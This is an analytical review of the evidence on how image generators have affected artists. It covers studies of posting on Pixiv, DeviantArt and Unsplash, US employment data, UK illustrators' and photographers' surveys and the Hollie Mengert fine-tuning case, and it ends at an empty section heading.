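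Freelancers who take on AI-related projects may get larger contracts, but not much better pay per hour. On Upwork, clients' fixed budgets for such projects were 52% higher than for other work of the same type in the same month. Clients' posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first three months. These averages cover every kind of AI-related job on the site, from chatbots to video, so they may not hold for illustrators.

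### Direct commissions and long-standing clients

An illustrator who gets book cover commissions by email from the same two publishers does not appear in these data. Freelance sites mostly host short jobs between people who have not worked together before, and Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to longer relationships. Losses in those relationships could be smaller or larger than the ones measured. A publisher that trusts an illustrator's judgement has a reason to keep hiring her, but if it stops, the loss will not show up in counts of online job postings.

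Zhang and colleagues came closest to observing direct commissions, but their data end in February 2023. No study with a comparison group has measured what has happened to private commissions since then, although generators have become far better at the hands, lettering and consistent characters that used to reveal an image as generated. These researchers also had no data on artists' total income.

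Other research follows artists for longer but has no data on payments. For instance, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) tracked what illustrators uploaded to the Japanese art site Pixiv.

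## Reading the evidence on attention and on artists who stop posting

Most private commissions leave no public record, but the pictures that illustrators post to attract clients do. Researchers have counted posts on the Japanese art site Pixiv, the art site DeviantArt and the photo library Unsplash. On all three, artists posted less after image generators arrived or after their work became training material. Competition from the generators seems to explain most of the fall on Pixiv, while the photographers on Unsplash were probably reacting to the use of their work for training.

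### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese anime and comics, with more than 100 million registered users. Viewing is free, and illustrators earn money when viewers subscribe, buy printed books or commission work. On 3 October 2022 NovelAI, an online subscription service from the American company Anlatan, launched its anime picture generator. Anyone could use it for as little as $10 a month, and many people posted the results on Pixiv. A leaked copy soon reached the Chinese customers and artists on Mihuashi.

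Kim and colleagues compared Pixiv's illustrators with its comic artists before and after the launch. The generators of 2022 could make an attractive single picture, but they often changed a character's hair or clothes from one picture to the next, which made them poorly suited to comics. In November 2022, about 22% of illustration posts and 4% of comic posts were AI-generated.

The researchers used nearly 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 and focused on the 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch. The illustrators posted 10.1% less than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval about 5% to 15%). The average illustrator had been posting about 1.6 pictures a month, so this is about one picture fewer every six months.

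Only 0.49% of these established illustrators and 0.27% of these established comic artists made more than half of their later posts with AI. Those figures don't count anyone who used a generator for rough sketches, but they fit the pattern on the rest of the site, where illustrators who joined after the launch supplied about 90% of the AI-generated pictures. The newcomers who relied on AI posted about 15 pictures a month each, ten times as many as an established illustrator.

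The busiest 1% of illustrators, who had been posting about 12 or more pictures a month, cut their posts by about 15%, while the least active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that generators helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also think that earlier studies, which covered only prominent artists, overstated the effect on everyone else.

The 10.1% fall leaves out artists who stopped posting entirely, because the analysis follows each artist only from first post to last. An illustrator whose final post was in September 2022 is missing from the data for the months after the launch, rather than counted as zero. If the launch drove away more illustrators than comic artists, the real fall was larger.

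### Whether comic artists are a fair comparison

In the eight months before the launch, illustrators and comic artists posted at similar rates from month to month, and the gap opened only afterwards. But other events could have affected comic artists differently. In August 2022 Comic Market, a large fair for self-published comics, held its first summer event since the pandemic, and Kim and colleagues suggest that comic artists posted more to advertise what they were selling. If the revival of such fairs kept comic artists' posts 5% higher through the following winter, the illustrators' true loss would be about 5.6%, not 10.1%.

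Kim and colleagues class artists as commercial if more than half of their posts link to shops or paid subscriptions. They report that commercial illustrators posted 14.3% less, against 9.4% less for other illustrators. The 14.3% is poor evidence that illustrators who sell their work cut back more than hobbyists did, because it comes from a comparison with commercial comic artists, who posted about 12% more after the launch relative to other comic artists. Relative to other illustrators, commercial illustrators posted about 6% more.

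Other flaws in the comparison make the loss look too small. Comic artists also draw single pictures, and about a fifth of them had put more than 40% of their earlier posts in the illustration category, so generators may have discouraged them too. Displaced illustrators could also have started drawing comics. The researchers cannot say whether these biases outweigh the effect of the fairs, so the true fall could be larger or smaller than 10.1%. Comic artists would make a worse comparison group today, because newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent.

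### Lost viewers

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures they like, saving them to a personal collection, and the site records the date. After the launch, existing and new illustrations received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer bookmarks a month than expected from the comparison with comics. Losing that much attention gives illustrators a reason to post less.

The size of this loss is less certain than the fall in posts, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Comic Market may explain this divergence. Midjourney, which opened to the public in July 2022, and Stable Diffusion, which followed in August, may also have already begun to draw attention away from illustrators.

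Kim and colleagues then tested whether illustrators lost more where they faced more generated pictures. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art of franchises such as Pokémon, so they could measure competition separately for 56 franchises and for original work. For each, they divided the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and almost zero for the manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen*.

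Bookmarks fell much more in the franchises with the most generated pictures. If generated pictures reached half of a franchise's earlier output, each illustration would lose an estimated 45% more of its bookmarks than in a franchise with none. Its illustrators would post only about 7% less, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Because the test compares illustrations with comics about the same franchise, a game losing popularity would not by itself produce this pattern. The results are good evidence that generated pictures took viewers from illustrators, but weaker evidence that this made illustrators post less.

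Some illustrators tried to avoid the tags and franchises that were crowded with generated pictures. Artists on Pixiv label their pictures with tags such as "black hair" so that viewers can find them. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were the most crowded with generated pictures reduced those tags from about 20% of the ones they used to about 18%. We would expect part of this drop anyway, since people chosen for an unusual habit tend to drift back towards the average. An artist can also drop a tag without changing the drawing. The 15% whose franchises were the most crowded also spread their work over more franchises, but only by about 0.06 a month, or one extra franchise for every 17 artists.

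### The protest on DeviantArt

DeviantArt launched a generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and entered its members' pictures into training by default. After two days of protest, it reversed the default and marked every picture on its site as opted out. Some artists had already closed their accounts or announced that they would stop posting.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists on DeviantArt with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of things they make, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. None of them used AI, and all had work in the site's daily showcase before 2021. After the launch, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft artists, with a 95% interval from 6% to 34%. When Lin compared the change in the number of works instead of the percentage change, the fall was 12% and not statistically significant. Part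 of the gap came from the craft artists publishing slightly more than before.

Lin collected the data ten months after the launch. By then, some of the angriest artists had probably deleted their accounts, which would remove them from the sample and make the estimate too low.

To find out whether artists were drawing less or only keeping their work off DeviantArt, Lin looked at 1,467 artists who also had professional Instagram accounts. Their DeviantArt posts fell by 24%, but their Instagram posts did not change significantly. This suggests a boycott of DeviantArt, although the interval for Instagram runs from an 18% fall to an 8% rise, so some decline in output is possible. The artists did not hold back their best work from DeviantArt either, since the pictures they posted on both sites remained as popular on Instagram, relative to their other posts there, as before.

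Lin argues that competition for viewers was not the cause, because views and downloads per picture did not fall significantly. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for views runs from a 24% fall to a 37% rise, and "favourites", DeviantArt's nearest equivalent to bookmarks, fell by a significant 22% in one version of the analysis. Lin attributes that fall to a few extremely popular works.

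The craft artists are also an imperfect comparison for measuring a reaction to training, because DeviantArt had opted their photographs in by default too. The digital artists differed in that a generator could easily imitate their work. They may have been afraid of being copied, angry about the default or discouraged by the sudden increase in generated pictures, and Lin's design cannot separate these reasons.

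### Photographers in a training dataset

The clearest test of how people react when their work is used for AI training comes from Unsplash, a free stock-photo site. In the summer of 2020 it released 25,000 of its roughly six million pictures as an AI training dataset, without paying the photographers or letting them opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who did not, about 12,000 people in all.

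The photographers in the dataset went on to upload about 37% fewer pictures than the others. Those with a single picture in it uploaded 22% fewer, and those with several uploaded 45% fewer. The reduction was about 34% before Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 and 49% afterwards.

Competition from generated pictures cannot easily explain this. No image generators were popular in 2020, and both groups had to compete with them once they arrived. The two groups had also behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the university where one of the researchers works. But the dataset was not a random sample of the site, and photographers with several pictures in it probably differed from those with one. The researchers also didn't ask anyone why they had stopped uploading.

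Other behaviour suggests that the photographers objected to the use of their work and had not lost interest in photography. Their Instagram activity did not change, and they were three times as likely as other photographers to join Unsplash+, a paid service that forbids AI training on their pictures. But they deleted the pictures already in the dataset no more often than other photographers deleted theirs, perhaps because they knew it was too late.

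### Protest, fear and competition

Peukert and colleagues come closest to measuring a reaction to training, because the groups they compared differed mainly in whether their pictures were in the dataset. Lin's result combines that reaction with the effect of competition, because DreamUp and the training default were introduced together. On Pixiv, illustrators could not tell from NovelAI's launch whose work had gone into the generator, and their losses rose with the number of generated pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore mainly measured competition, though some illustrators may have stopped posting out of anger or fear.

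Artists also seem to respond to a site's stance on generated art. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese sites and found that artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned generated art. In a presentation of the work, Fu (2026) adds that the increase held at least in the short term. According to Lin, an earlier version of the study found that posts on Lofter fell by 40% to 50% and stayed down even after the site removed the generator. The lasting drop looks more like lost trust than competition from the tool. The increase on Graffiti Kingdom is harder to interpret, because the ban also removed competition from generated art.

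Protest and fear of imitation can both lead artists to post less. Artists who are protesting want the site or the developer to change course and may return if it does, while those who fear imitation have reason to keep their work hidden for as long as developers can collect it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, takes its title from the wish to keep work out of training. Researchers have also built tools that alter a picture to make it less useful for training, which gives artists an alternative to hiding their work.

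### What fewer posts say about income

On Pixiv, only 2.3% of the established illustrators counted as commercial, so the 10.1% mostly reflects people who draw for pleasure. Unsplash's main library is free to use, so a photographer who stops uploading there gives up publicity rather than sales. An artist can also post less because she is busy with paid work. On Mihuashi, commission revenue rose after the NovelAI generator leaked, even though illustrators on Pixiv posted less in the same months.

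The lost bookmarks are a more worrying sign for people who live on subscriptions, but the effect on their income would take time to appear. Suppose an illustrator has 100 subscribers who pay $5 a month, and each month 5% of them leave and five new ones join. If new subscribers fell by 30%, in line with bookmarks, to 3.5 a month, her total would shrink towards 70 and her monthly income would fall from $500 towards $350. After six months, however, she would still have 92 subscribers and earn $460. Kim and colleagues had only six months of data after the launch and no income figures, so they could not have seen most of such a loss.

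The loss could also be smaller than 30%. Casual viewers who bookmark pictures but never pay may have been the first to switch to generated ones, while subscribers stayed because they cared about the artist. On DeviantArt, Lin found no significant change in the prices artists charged for high-resolution downloads, but the comparison covered only 252 artists, and they could have sold fewer downloads.

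Withdrawal can also cost artists money directly. Photographers on the stock site EyeEm could keep their pictures out of AI training only by deleting them, which also ended any licence sales, according to heise online's *EyeEm*. Deletion could take up to 180 days. An illustrator who takes down her portfolio to keep it from developers also hides it from clients. The training causes that loss, because she would have kept the pictures up if developers had needed her permission.

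### Whether withdrawal could starve the models

Image generators could discourage the people whose new pictures later models need, much as a parasite can run short of food if it weakens its host too much. Peukert and colleagues estimate that Unsplash received 19,313 fewer new pictures because it released 25,000, which is a poor result if the site wants to keep supplying developers.

But the losses are small compared with the number of pictures developers already have. Those 19,313 pictures equal about 0.3% of Unsplash's library. According to Esade, the researchers estimate that the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5% over three years. If developers had 10 million illustrations and artists added a million a year, a 10% fall in posting would leave 14.5 million after five years instead of 15 million, about 3% fewer, and even a 37% fall would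 leave about 12% fewer.

The shortage would be worse among new pictures, for which developers still need living artists. In the same example, a 37% fall would remove more than a third of each year's supply. The busiest artists on Pixiv cut back the most. Developers also now have to sort the remaining human pictures from generated pictures, which can degrade later models if they replace real ones in training. Pixiv's labels make this easier, but most of the web has no such labels.

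Artists have mostly withdrawn from particular sites rather than from public view. Neither Lin nor Peukert and colleagues found a significant change on Instagram, so a developer able to collect pictures there would have lost very little. Meta, which owns Instagram, trains on its users' material. A boycott of DeviantArt may therefore punish DeviantArt while leaving the supply of new pictures almost intact.

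A real shortage would require many artists to stop drawing, or to show their work only to paying customers, for years. Kim and colleagues' data end in March 2023, too early to show whether losing viewers eventually led artists to do either.

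## Reading employment statistics and artists' surveys

Counts of posts and bookmarks do not measure what artists earn. Government statistics on jobs and pay seem to conflict with artists' associations' surveys of illustrators and photographers about lost work. In US statistics up to 2024, Makridis found no clear fall in earnings in the artistic occupations whose work AI can most easily do. In a 2026 survey by the UK's Association of Illustrators, 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI.

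### Pay, jobs and hours in US statistics

Makridis compared artistic occupations, ranking them by an exposure index, published in 2024, that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, his article for the polling company Gallup, gives some of the scores.

| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
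| Music directors and composers | about 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | about 0.54 |
| Art directors, disc jockeys, producers and directors | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | about 0.18 |
| Dancers | about 0.04 |

He then used difference-in-differences to test whether pay, employment and hours changed differently in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. His data cover 2017 to 2024 and come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about their payrolls and so misses freelancers, while the Census Bureau surveys households and includes the self-employed.

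In the employers' figures, pay grew slightly faster in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Only some versions of the analysis show slower employment growth in the exposed occupations in 2023. In the household figures, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024. Their hours rose more clearly and stayed higher.

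With earnings nearly unchanged, the longer hours could mean lower pay per hour. In his summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be trying out more versions of their work before pay has adjusted. But the rise in hours began in 2022. The Census Bureau asks about the previous 12 months, so people interviewed that year described work done almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Something else probably started the rise, perhaps the recovery from the pandemic.

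### Limits of the US figures for illustrators

The index measures exposure to language models, not image generators. Composers rank highest, although image generators cannot compose music. Comparing occupations with high and low scores could therefore miss losses caused by image generators. Suppose image generators cut the pay of animators and craft artists by 10% and did not affect composers and actors. Composers and animators, who have high scores, would lose 5% on average, and so would craft artists and actors, who have low scores. The comparison would show no effect, even though half of the occupations had lost pay.

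Illustrators are also hard to separate out in employment statistics. The US classification groups them with painters and sculptors, whose buyers mostly want a physical object. A fall in the price of magazine illustrations could therefore be hidden in the average for the whole occupation.

The employers' figures are also slow to reflect change. The Bureau builds each year's estimates from responses gathered over three years, so the 2023 figures still include answers from before the first popular image generators. The household survey is better on both counts, but it relies on what people remember earning and classifies them by their current job. If an illustrator becomes a teaching assistant, the survey counts her as one, and the artists' average doesn't include her lost income.

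Given these limits, Makridis's main finding still holds in a narrower form. American artists as a whole did not suffer a collapse in earnings by 2024, and those whose work overlaps most with ChatGPT's did no worse than the rest. He warns against taking this as reassurance that AI will not displace artists, since employers and clients can cut hiring before they cut rates.

### Politano's count of lost jobs

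*Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis by the data journalist Joseph Politano, who added up jobs instead of comparing occupations. He found that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Politano calls this one of the worst stretches for media employment in modern US history, comparable only with the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The steepest losses were in digital arts such as graphic design, and in broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording, while museums and the performing arts added jobs.

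Wilkins's headline blames AI, and the pattern roughly fits that explanation, because a generator can replace a poster design more easily than a ballet. But we would expect much the same pattern if audiences had returned to theatres after the pandemic while streaming companies cut their budgets and newspapers kept shrinking.

Politano's total has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much AI reduced employment. If 150,000 of the 200,000 lost jobs would have disappeared anyway, AI reduced employment by 50,000. If the industries would otherwise have added 50,000 jobs, AI reduced employment by 250,000.

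Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) describes a similar decline but reaches the opposite conclusion. California's creative economy lost roughly 114,000 jobs after late 2022, about 14% of the total, and the report's opening headline includes the words "But Not Because of AI". Employment fell by 29.6% in film, television and sound, and by 33.8% in traditional media. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, which is a good reason to doubt that AI explains most of the loss in film. But a comparison is needed to rule AI out altogether, just as it is to blame AI.

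Both counts also mainly measure employment by industry, which places a film studio's accountant in the creative industries but not an illustrator on the staff of a toy manufacturer. Payroll counts miss most freelancers, which matters a great deal for illustration. In *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025), a survey by Germany's illustrators' association, Illustratoren Organisation, 75% of the 856 respondents were self-employed as their main occupation.

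### The illustrators' survey

Surveys can reach freelancers directly, but their results depend on who answers. The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' survey *AI and the Future of Illustration* opens with a list of harms, including reduced fees, shorter deadlines and the unauthorised use of artists' work. The association says it will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. But it also welcomes illustrators whom AI has affected "directly, indirectly, or not at all", and asks readers to pass the survey on to other illustrators, agents, educators and graduates.

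Someone who has just lost a client has more reason to spend ten minutes on the survey than someone whose year has gone normally. The list of harms could also prompt respondents to link a lower fee to AI for the first time. Still, an association that wants to change government policy has good reason to collect evidence this way, and it states its purpose openly in the invitation.

The survey drew 549 responses. The Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) gives the fullest set of results:

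| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had lost work because a client chose generative AI | 46% |
| Illustration income fell in the past 12 months | over 50% |
| Illustration income fell by more than half | 22% |
| Had received AI-generated pictures in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had been asked to copy, alter or redraw AI-generated pictures | 36% |
| Under pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
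| Under pressure to deliver faster | 27% |

Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, describes the 36% as illustrators hired to copy AI-generated art. Some may have found the task humiliating, but the client was still paying a person, possibly less than for an original drawing. Corrêa de Brito also reports that comic artists had lost opportunities to AI, although the generators of 2022 were too inconsistent to threaten them much.

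The association's figure for lost work rose 14 points in a year, from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. That is too much to put down to chance, because the margin of error on 46% of 549 people is about four points. A change in who answered could still explain part of the rise, especially as the 2026 report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. The figure also counts anyone who has ever lost work in this way, so for a fixed group of people it cannot fall. If the same illustrators had answered both times, the rise would mean that about one in five of those who had not lost work by 2025 (14 of every 68) had since lost some for the first time. It would not mean that illustrators lost more jobs in 2026 than in 2025.

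The overall figure also depends on the mix of respondents. Among those who described themselves as belonging to a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, against 36% of everyone else. Since the overall figure was 46%, about 42% of respondents must have placed themselves in a marginalised group. If the share among all UK illustrators were 25%, the same rates of lost work would give an overall figure of 42% instead of 46%.

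The association's finding on income has no baseline. The research centre CREATe found that the median self-employed income of UK visual artists fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, or nearly 5% a year. Most of that decline came before image generators reached the public. If the association had asked the same question in 2015, many illustrators would probably have reported a fall then too. In its report, the association also warns against blaming AI alone when the economy is weak and clients have been squeezing creative budgets for years.

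Some artists, however, lost a lot. Of the respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, over half put the loss at £2,500 or more in the past year, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. CREATe found that UK visual artists' median income from self-employment was £12,500. The estimates of lost work may be too high or too low. An illustrator may assume that AI took a client who had run out of money, and she will never hear about potential clients who used a generator instead of looking for an illustrator.

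### The photographers' survey

The Association of Photographers, a UK professional body, surveyed its own members in January 2026. The result is easier to judge because we know roughly how many people could have answered. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that about 600 of an estimated 3,000 members responded. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the headline figure of 58% was the same a year earlier.

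Respondents also reported licensing 65% fewer commissioned pictures than the year before, yet their income rose by 10%. A photographer who loses a £600 product shoot to a generator but picks up two weddings counts towards the 58% and can still earn more that year. The members who replied in 2026 may also have been more prosperous than those who replied in 2025. Either way, the 58% figure does not measure the share of photographers who became poorer.

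The association's financial figures are much less reliable. The average reported loss rose 142%, from about £14,400 to £34,900 a year. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) describes this as a 142% fall in income, but income cannot fall by more than 100% unless it turns negative.

The £34,900 average may also rest on very few people. PetaPixel prints the total loss as "£1,012 million" but converts it to $1.4 million, so the intended figure must be £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29 people. About 348 respondents said they had lost work, so apparently only one in twelve of them gave a figure for the loss. Those 29 probably include the people with the biggest and most obvious losses. If the other 319 had lost almost nothing, the average for all 348 would be about £2,900.

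### The survey of verified artists

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, checked respondents more carefully than either association did. They surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026, 218 of whom lived in the United States. They recruited 35 through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through social media, including Bluesky, Tumblr and Discord, where the first author, also an illustrator, asked contacts to pass on a screening form. Applicants had to provide evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the survey. Participants received no payment.

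Of those who answered the question about income, 54% said generative AI had reduced theirs and 43% were neutral. But 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. The gap suggests that many artists who see the market getting worse have so far maintained their own earnings. A few had gained. One illustrator said the spread of generated art "just brought me more customers", because people turned out to care about handmade things. Another participant had lost a job, and a costume designer was planning to leave the field for a doctorate.

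Checking portfolios keeps out impostors, but it doesn't affect which real artists choose to take part. The researchers acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong, negative experiences.

Jiang and colleagues seem to have reached a part of the profession that is particularly opposed to generative AI. Of their participants, 99% disliked it and 85% never used it in their work. In the German survey, which the association sent to its members and also advertised on social media, 44% of illustrators used generative AI for something, though only 7% used it to make pictures. In a Gallup survey that Makridis analysed, about a quarter of people in artistic occupations used AI frequently. The three figures should not match exactly, because the Gallup group includes musicians and art directors and the questions differed, but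 the gap is wide. The 54% that Jiang and colleagues found describes their participants well and may overstate the share among illustrators in general.

### How far non-response could move a figure

The photographers' survey allows a rough calculation of the damage that missing answers can do. If r is the share of people who responded, p the share of respondents who lost work, and q the share of non-respondents who lost work, then:

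true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Here r is 20%, p is 58%, and q is unknown. If none of the 2,400 members who did not reply had lost any work, the true share would be 348 out of 3,000, or about 12%. If all of them had, it would be 2,748 out of 3,000, or about 92%. Without an assumption about the non-respondents, the survey shows only that the share lies between 12% and 92%. The usual margin of error for 600 people, about four points either way, is much narrower because it assumes that the 600 were a random sample.

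Both extremes are unlikely, and a moderate assumption gives a more useful range. Suppose that photographers who had lost work were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't. If t is the true share who lost work, they make up 2t / (1 + t) of respondents. Setting this equal to 58% gives t = 41%. If they were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be 32%. The busiest or most discouraged members may also have skipped the survey, in which case the true share would be higher than 58%.

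The same calculation lowers the illustrators' 46% to about 30% if those who lost work were twice as likely to respond. But no one can work out proper bounds for that survey, or for Jiang and colleagues', because people passed the invitations along and the number of recipients is unknown.

Even on the least favourable reading of the surveys, at least 348 photographers and about 250 illustrators reported that clients had used AI in place of their work. An occupation-wide average cannot disprove these reports. The surveys are good evidence that clients have replaced some established professionals' work with AI, but weak evidence of how common this is.

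### How both can be right

Suppose that a country has 1,000 artists, in three groups.

| Group | Number | Yearly income | Change after generators | Number answering a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried artists and art directors | 600 | $60,000 | +2% | 30 |
| Freelancers in fields that generators cannot do | 300 | $30,000 | none | 15 |
| Freelance illustrators | 100 | $20,000 | −30% | 50 |

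The salaried artists together gain $720,000 and the illustrators together lose $600,000, so average income rises by about 0.3%. A researcher using national statistics would report no fall in average earnings. Half of the illustrators and 5% of the other artists answer the survey, so 50 of the 95 respondents, or 53%, report a loss. A journalist would write that more than half of artists had lost income to AI. The true share is 10%, and each of those artists has lost nearly a third of their income.

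Several findings fit this picture. In a study of UK creative workers, Queen Mary University of London found that freelancers and others without standard contracts faced the highest risks, while only a few employees reported improvements. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey in which median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and the UK but falling for part-time illustrators. More illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field. Researchers also found somewhat fewer jobs for designers on freelance platforms.

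Timing probably explains more of the disagreement. Makridis's data end in 2024, while Jiang and colleagues and the two British associations surveyed artists in late 2025 and 2026. In the German association's surveys, the share of illustrators who felt the effects of image generators rose from 23% in 2023 to 63% in 2025. Those illustrators did not necessarily lose money, but if losses followed a similar path, many came too late to appear in Makridis's data.

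The example favors the surveys by assuming that freelance illustrators lost 30%. The same pair of results would appear if they had lost 5%, because a survey that counts people who lost any work doesn't distinguish a small loss from a ruinous one, and the national average would barely change in either case.

### Records that would settle the size of the loss

Tax records would do the most to fill this gap in the evidence, because they cover the same people from year to year and do not depend on who chooses to answer a survey. In the UK, self-employed people report their income and expenses each year. With permission, researchers could link an artists' association's 2021 membership list to members' tax returns from before and after image generators arrived. Everyone on the list would stay in the study, including those who later resigned or took other work. Researchers could then compare illustrators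 with artists whose work generators cannot do, such as muralists, and report both the average change in income and how many people lost at least a tenth or a third of theirs.

The same link would show how misleading the surveys are. If the 600 photographers who answered had much the same income history as the 2,400 who didn't, we could trust the 58% more.

In a few weeks and at lower cost, the association could pick 100 of the 2,400 nonrespondents at random and telephone them until nearly all had replied. Suppose that 90 answered and 30 of them had lost work. Depending on the other ten, between 30% and 40% of the 100 would have lost work, which implies a share of about 36% to 44% for the whole membership. Sampling error would add about eight points on either side, but the range would still be far narrower than 12% to 92%.

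Tax returns don't record hours worked or the reason for a fall in income, so researchers would still need to ask a sample of the people who filed them how long they worked and which clients had left.

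## Separating the effect of training from the effect of competition

Even complete tax records would show only how much illustrators lost to image generators, not how much of that loss came from training without consent, because illustrators might have lost the same work to a generator trained only on licensed images. For example, a café owner who wants a teapot drawn for her menu will probably accept one from any generator that draws it well enough, whether or not its training images were licensed.

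The studies of freelance sites and the stock library don't separate the two effects either. Goldberg and Lam's estimate that sales of human-made pictures fell by 28% to 34% includes sales that would have been lost to a licensed model anyway. In the invented example, illustrators lost 20 to generators and would have lost 16 to licensed models alone, but none of these studies estimates the real split. Peukert and colleagues isolated how photographers reacted to training, but not how buyers did.

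The evidence from Mihuashi only partly separates the two effects. The leaked NovelAI generator made only anime-style pictures, and Zhang and colleagues found that prices for anime characters fell relative to prices for wallpapers, so the effect was concentrated in the kind of art the generator had learned to make. But a generator trained on anime art with the artists' permission would presumably have lowered prices too.

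### Tests that would isolate the training

One test compares buyers who may use only licensed models with buyers who may use any generator or none. Suppose a publishing group randomly assigns its imprints to these three policies for two years. Imprints that ban generators commission 50 illustrations a month each, those limited to licensed models commission 41, and those that may use any generator commission 38. Allowing any generator then reduces commissions by 12 a month per imprint, and 9 of those 12 would be lost even if the imprints used only licensed models.

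Random assignment matters because a publisher that chooses licensed models probably already cares more about artists. Even with random assignment, the test could overstate the effect of training without consent. If developers had needed permission from the start, they would have spent more on licensed models, which might then have been better than today's and taken more work from artists.

Another test is to remove an artist's work from a generator and track her sales. This would be most useful for artists whose names customers type into prompts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) mentions that some developers already make their models refuse requests for work in a particular author's style. If a developer blocked artists' names in randomly ordered batches, researchers could compare the commissions of artists already blocked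 with those of artists not yet blocked.

Artists could also run a version of this test themselves. The tool Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. In their surveys, 93% of artists rated the protection successful. If several thousand illustrators let a coin toss decide whether they used Glaze, a later gap in income between the two groups would suggest how much imitation costs them. The study would have to be large, because most illustrators would never have attracted an imitator, and the protection would have to work against newer generators.

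The most direct test is an experiment that varies the options buyers have. Suppose 3,000 people each need a book cover, and researchers divide them into three equal groups. In the first group, 900 of the 1,000 hire a particular illustrator and the others go without. In the second, buyers can also use a generator that never trained on her work, and 700 hire her. In the third, they can use a version that did train on her work, and 550 hire her. She loses 200 clients to competition from the generator alone and another 150 because it trained on her work.

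Verma and colleagues concluded that building two large models whose training data differ only in one artist's pictures would cost too much. Fine-tuning is cheaper because researchers can compare the same model before and after it trains on her portfolio. The original model would have to be trained without her pictures, or the first measurement would already include some of their effect.

Buyers would also need to spend real money and know which images were made by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds that people tend to think the art they like was made by humans, and cites earlier evidence that they rate a picture lower once they learn AI made it. A blind test could therefore exaggerate how many clients would switch to AI. But the study has no data on purchases, so it doesn't show whether clients would still choose AI images at a few cents each despite rating them lower.

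### The model made from Hollie Mengert's drawings

In the autumn of 2022, Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned that a Reddit user had published a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 32 of her illustrations. Anyone could download it for free and type her name into the prompt to get a picture in her style. Shan and colleagues call this the first well-known case of its kind.

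Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion*, interviewed Mengert and the model's maker, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada who hoped to make comic books. Kalu had not known Mengert's work until he helped another user who was trying to imitate it. Training the model took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

Mengert said she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She also could not have agreed on her own, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of the drawings. She found it invasive to have her name on the model. After Baio passed this on, Kalu gave the model a generic name and added a note that she had no connection with it, but it could imitate her as well as before. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

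Kalu's model clearly depended on Mengert's work, and she had not consented to its use. Kalu conceded that this differed from ordinary training because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". The evidence that she lost income is much weaker. Baio does not report that she lost a client, and Mengert thought the model had picked up her brushwork and colours but not the expressive characters that people hire her to draw. If she was right, her clients had little reason to switch to the model.

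### How closely generators imitate living artists

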